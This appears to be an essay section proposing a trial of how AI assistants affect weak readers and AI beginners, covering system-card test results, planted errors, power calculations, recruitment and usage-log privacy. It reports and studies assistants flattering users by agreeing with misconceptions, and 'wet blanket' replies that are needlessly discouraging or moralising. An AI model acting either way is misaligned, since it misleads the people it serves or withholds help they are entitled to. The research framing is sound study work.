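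Some of these tests suit ordinary users well. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens at those settings. It also adjusted the health scores for length, so a model could not raise its score just by writing longer answers.

The tests of factual errors are less suitable for beginners. One set uses conversations that users flagged as containing a mistake. Users can only flag mistakes they notice, so this set probably leaves out many of the errors that mislead beginners most. OpenAI also tested difficult medical, legal and financial questions without relying on users' flags, but those tests don't show what people do with the answers.

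The card gives another example of tests with simulated and real users giving different results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 97% with the previous model to 90% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Reporting both is good practice, because a model could easily reduce one problem by making the other worse.

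Anthropic's list of safety areas for Claude Opus 5 includes child safety, user wellbeing and bias, but not reading skill or experience with AI. Developers don't usually know how well a user reads, so they can't break down ordinary usage by reading skill, but they could break down the results of a study that tests participants' reading first.

### A trial that could answer the question

A useful trial would separate reading skill from experience with AI. Margaret reads well but is new to AI, while Tomasz reads slowly but has a fair idea of what chatbots can do. Researchers would give everyone a short reading test, ask how often they had used AI assistants, and recruit enough people with each of the four combinations of high or low reading skill and AI experience. They would also measure digital skills and knowledge of the topics the trial covers. Years of schooling and self-ratings would be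 poor substitutes for these tests.

Participants should be able to speak or type in the language they normally use. But if weak readers mostly chose speech, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from reading skill or from listening to answers. They could avoid this by randomly assigning speech or text to people who can use both. They would also need to check the transcripts for misheard questions, which would add errors that weren't part of the test.

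In the first part, each person would make 20 everyday decisions with an assistant's help, such as when to give the next dose of a medicine. The assistant would be wrong on five of them. That error rate is higher than a good current assistant's, but at 5%, each person would see only one wrong answer. The errors should be ones that models have actually made, including omitted warnings, because invented errors may be too easy to spot.

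Each person's overreliance rate would be how often they follow the five wrong answers, and their underreliance rate would be how often they reject the 15 right ones. Participants would see the advice straight away, as they would at home. A comparison group would make the same decisions with whatever help they normally use, to show how many mistakes people make without the assistant.

The second part would test sycophancy with common misconceptions, such as the belief that a fever of 39°C damages a child's brain. Participants would first state their beliefs. The researchers would then randomly assign them to an assistant that agrees with mistaken beliefs or one that corrects them, and count how many of their final decisions were wrong.

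The two assistants should differ only in whether they correct people. For example, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared agreeable and neutral assistants, and in some studies a challenging one, giving each the same instructions about tone, format and style. Adding a neutral assistant to this test would show how much of any difference came from the agreement and how much from the correction.

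The researchers should also run a separate analysis of the people who started with a mistaken belief. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether sycophancy harmed beginners more because beginners had more misconceptions or because they were more easily reassured about each one.

Random assignment would give strong evidence of what sycophancy does within each group. The comparison between groups would be weaker, because researchers can't assign people to read badly. Weak readers may also be older, poorer or more tired, and adjusting for such differences never removes their effects completely.

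Planting errors is ethical only if nobody leaves believing them. Researchers should go through every wrong answer with each participant before the session ends, aloud if necessary, and ask them to explain the right one. They should also give participants the correct answers to keep, on paper or as a recording. Correcting the errors protects other people too, since participants may pass on what they heard, as one of the health workers in India did. Nobody should get planted errors about a problem they currently have, so a pregnant woman should not get wrong advice about pregnancy.

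### How many people would it need?

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (a 5% significance level). If each person provides one yes-or-no result, the approximate number needed is:

People in each group = 7.85 × number of groups × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ gap²

Here *p* is the typical rate of following wrong answers or making wrong decisions, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. When *p* is near 50%, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.248, so detecting a 10-point gap between two groups requires 7.85 × 2 × 0.248 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 people in each group.

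Testing whether sycophancy harms one group more than another takes more participants because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. These invented figures show a case where sycophancy adds 10 points more harm among weak readers.

| | Wrong decisions with the corrective assistant | Wrong decisions with the sycophantic assistant | Added by sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong readers | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
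| Weak readers | 45% | 60% | 15 points |

There are now four groups, so each needs about 780 people, for a total of about 3,100. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 would require four times as many people.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because someone who follows one wrong answer is more likely to follow another. If the correlation between a person's answers were 0.2, five answers from one person would give about as much information as single answers from 2.8 people. The first comparison would then need about 140 people in each group. The second would need about 280 in each of four groups, or 1,120 in all, slightly fewer than Bean and colleagues recruited. The true correlation could be higher, so researchers should estimate it in a small pilot.

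A much smaller trial, with 100 people in each group and one result per person, could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. If it found no clear difference, a developer might wrongly conclude that weak readers were as safe as everyone else.

### Why online panels won't do

Online panels are cheap and quick, but they exclude many of the people the trial is meant to study. To join one, a person has to find the website, create an account, read study descriptions and follow written instructions. Bean and colleagues used a panel and required participants to speak English. Another 493 people started the study but didn't finish, and 392 got no further than the opening questionnaire. Some may have found the questionnaire hard to read, but nobody knows how many.

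Matching a panel to the population by age and sex doesn't solve this, because even its older members are people who joined a website. Giving extra weight to the few weak readers who joined doesn't either, since they may be unusually comfortable online.

Finding weak readers through panels is also expensive. About 26% of adults in the OECD's survey were at or below Level 1, so researchers would need to test about 1,500 people from the general population to find 390 of them. If only 5% of a panel's members read that poorly, researchers would need to test 7,800 members to find the same number.

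Researchers could instead recruit at adult education classes, libraries, clinics and workplaces, and pay people for their time and travel. Classes alone would not be enough, because they attract people who have already sought help. They could miss someone like Tomasz, a busy tradesman who may never have told anyone that he finds reading hard. The reading test should be private, and researchers should explain that they are testing the assistant, not the person.

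Where participant panels are scarce, it can help to ask participants to invite people they know, as Seshadri and colleagues did in Nigeria, but friends tend to resemble each other. The study recruited only people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Even in the United States, it found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over, about half as many as planned.

### What usage logs could add

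Records of real conversations could show what a trial can't, because they contain the questions people actually ask, in their own words, rather than questions that researchers have chosen. They also show whether someone opened a source, asked for a simpler version or gave up after the first answer.

But logs don't show whether a person took the pills or how well they read. A company could guess reading skill from spelling, but it would often be wrong, and it would be building a sensitive profile of people without their consent.

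Sharing users' conversations for testing could seriously compromise their privacy, because people ask assistants about illness, debt and violence at home. Removing names may not hide who wrote a detailed account of a family quarrel in a small village. Shared phones make consent harder to obtain, since the person who agreed to share the conversations may not be the one who asked the question. If people fear that others will read their messages, some will avoid sensitive questions, as one of the health workers in India did.

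A safer approach would be to ask volunteers from the trial to share their conversations for a month. The researchers would already know how well the volunteers read. Volunteers could delete anything private first, and a researcher could phone to ask what they did after getting a few of the answers. The volunteers would probably ask fewer embarrassing questions than usual, so the study would still miss some of the situations where people most need good advice.
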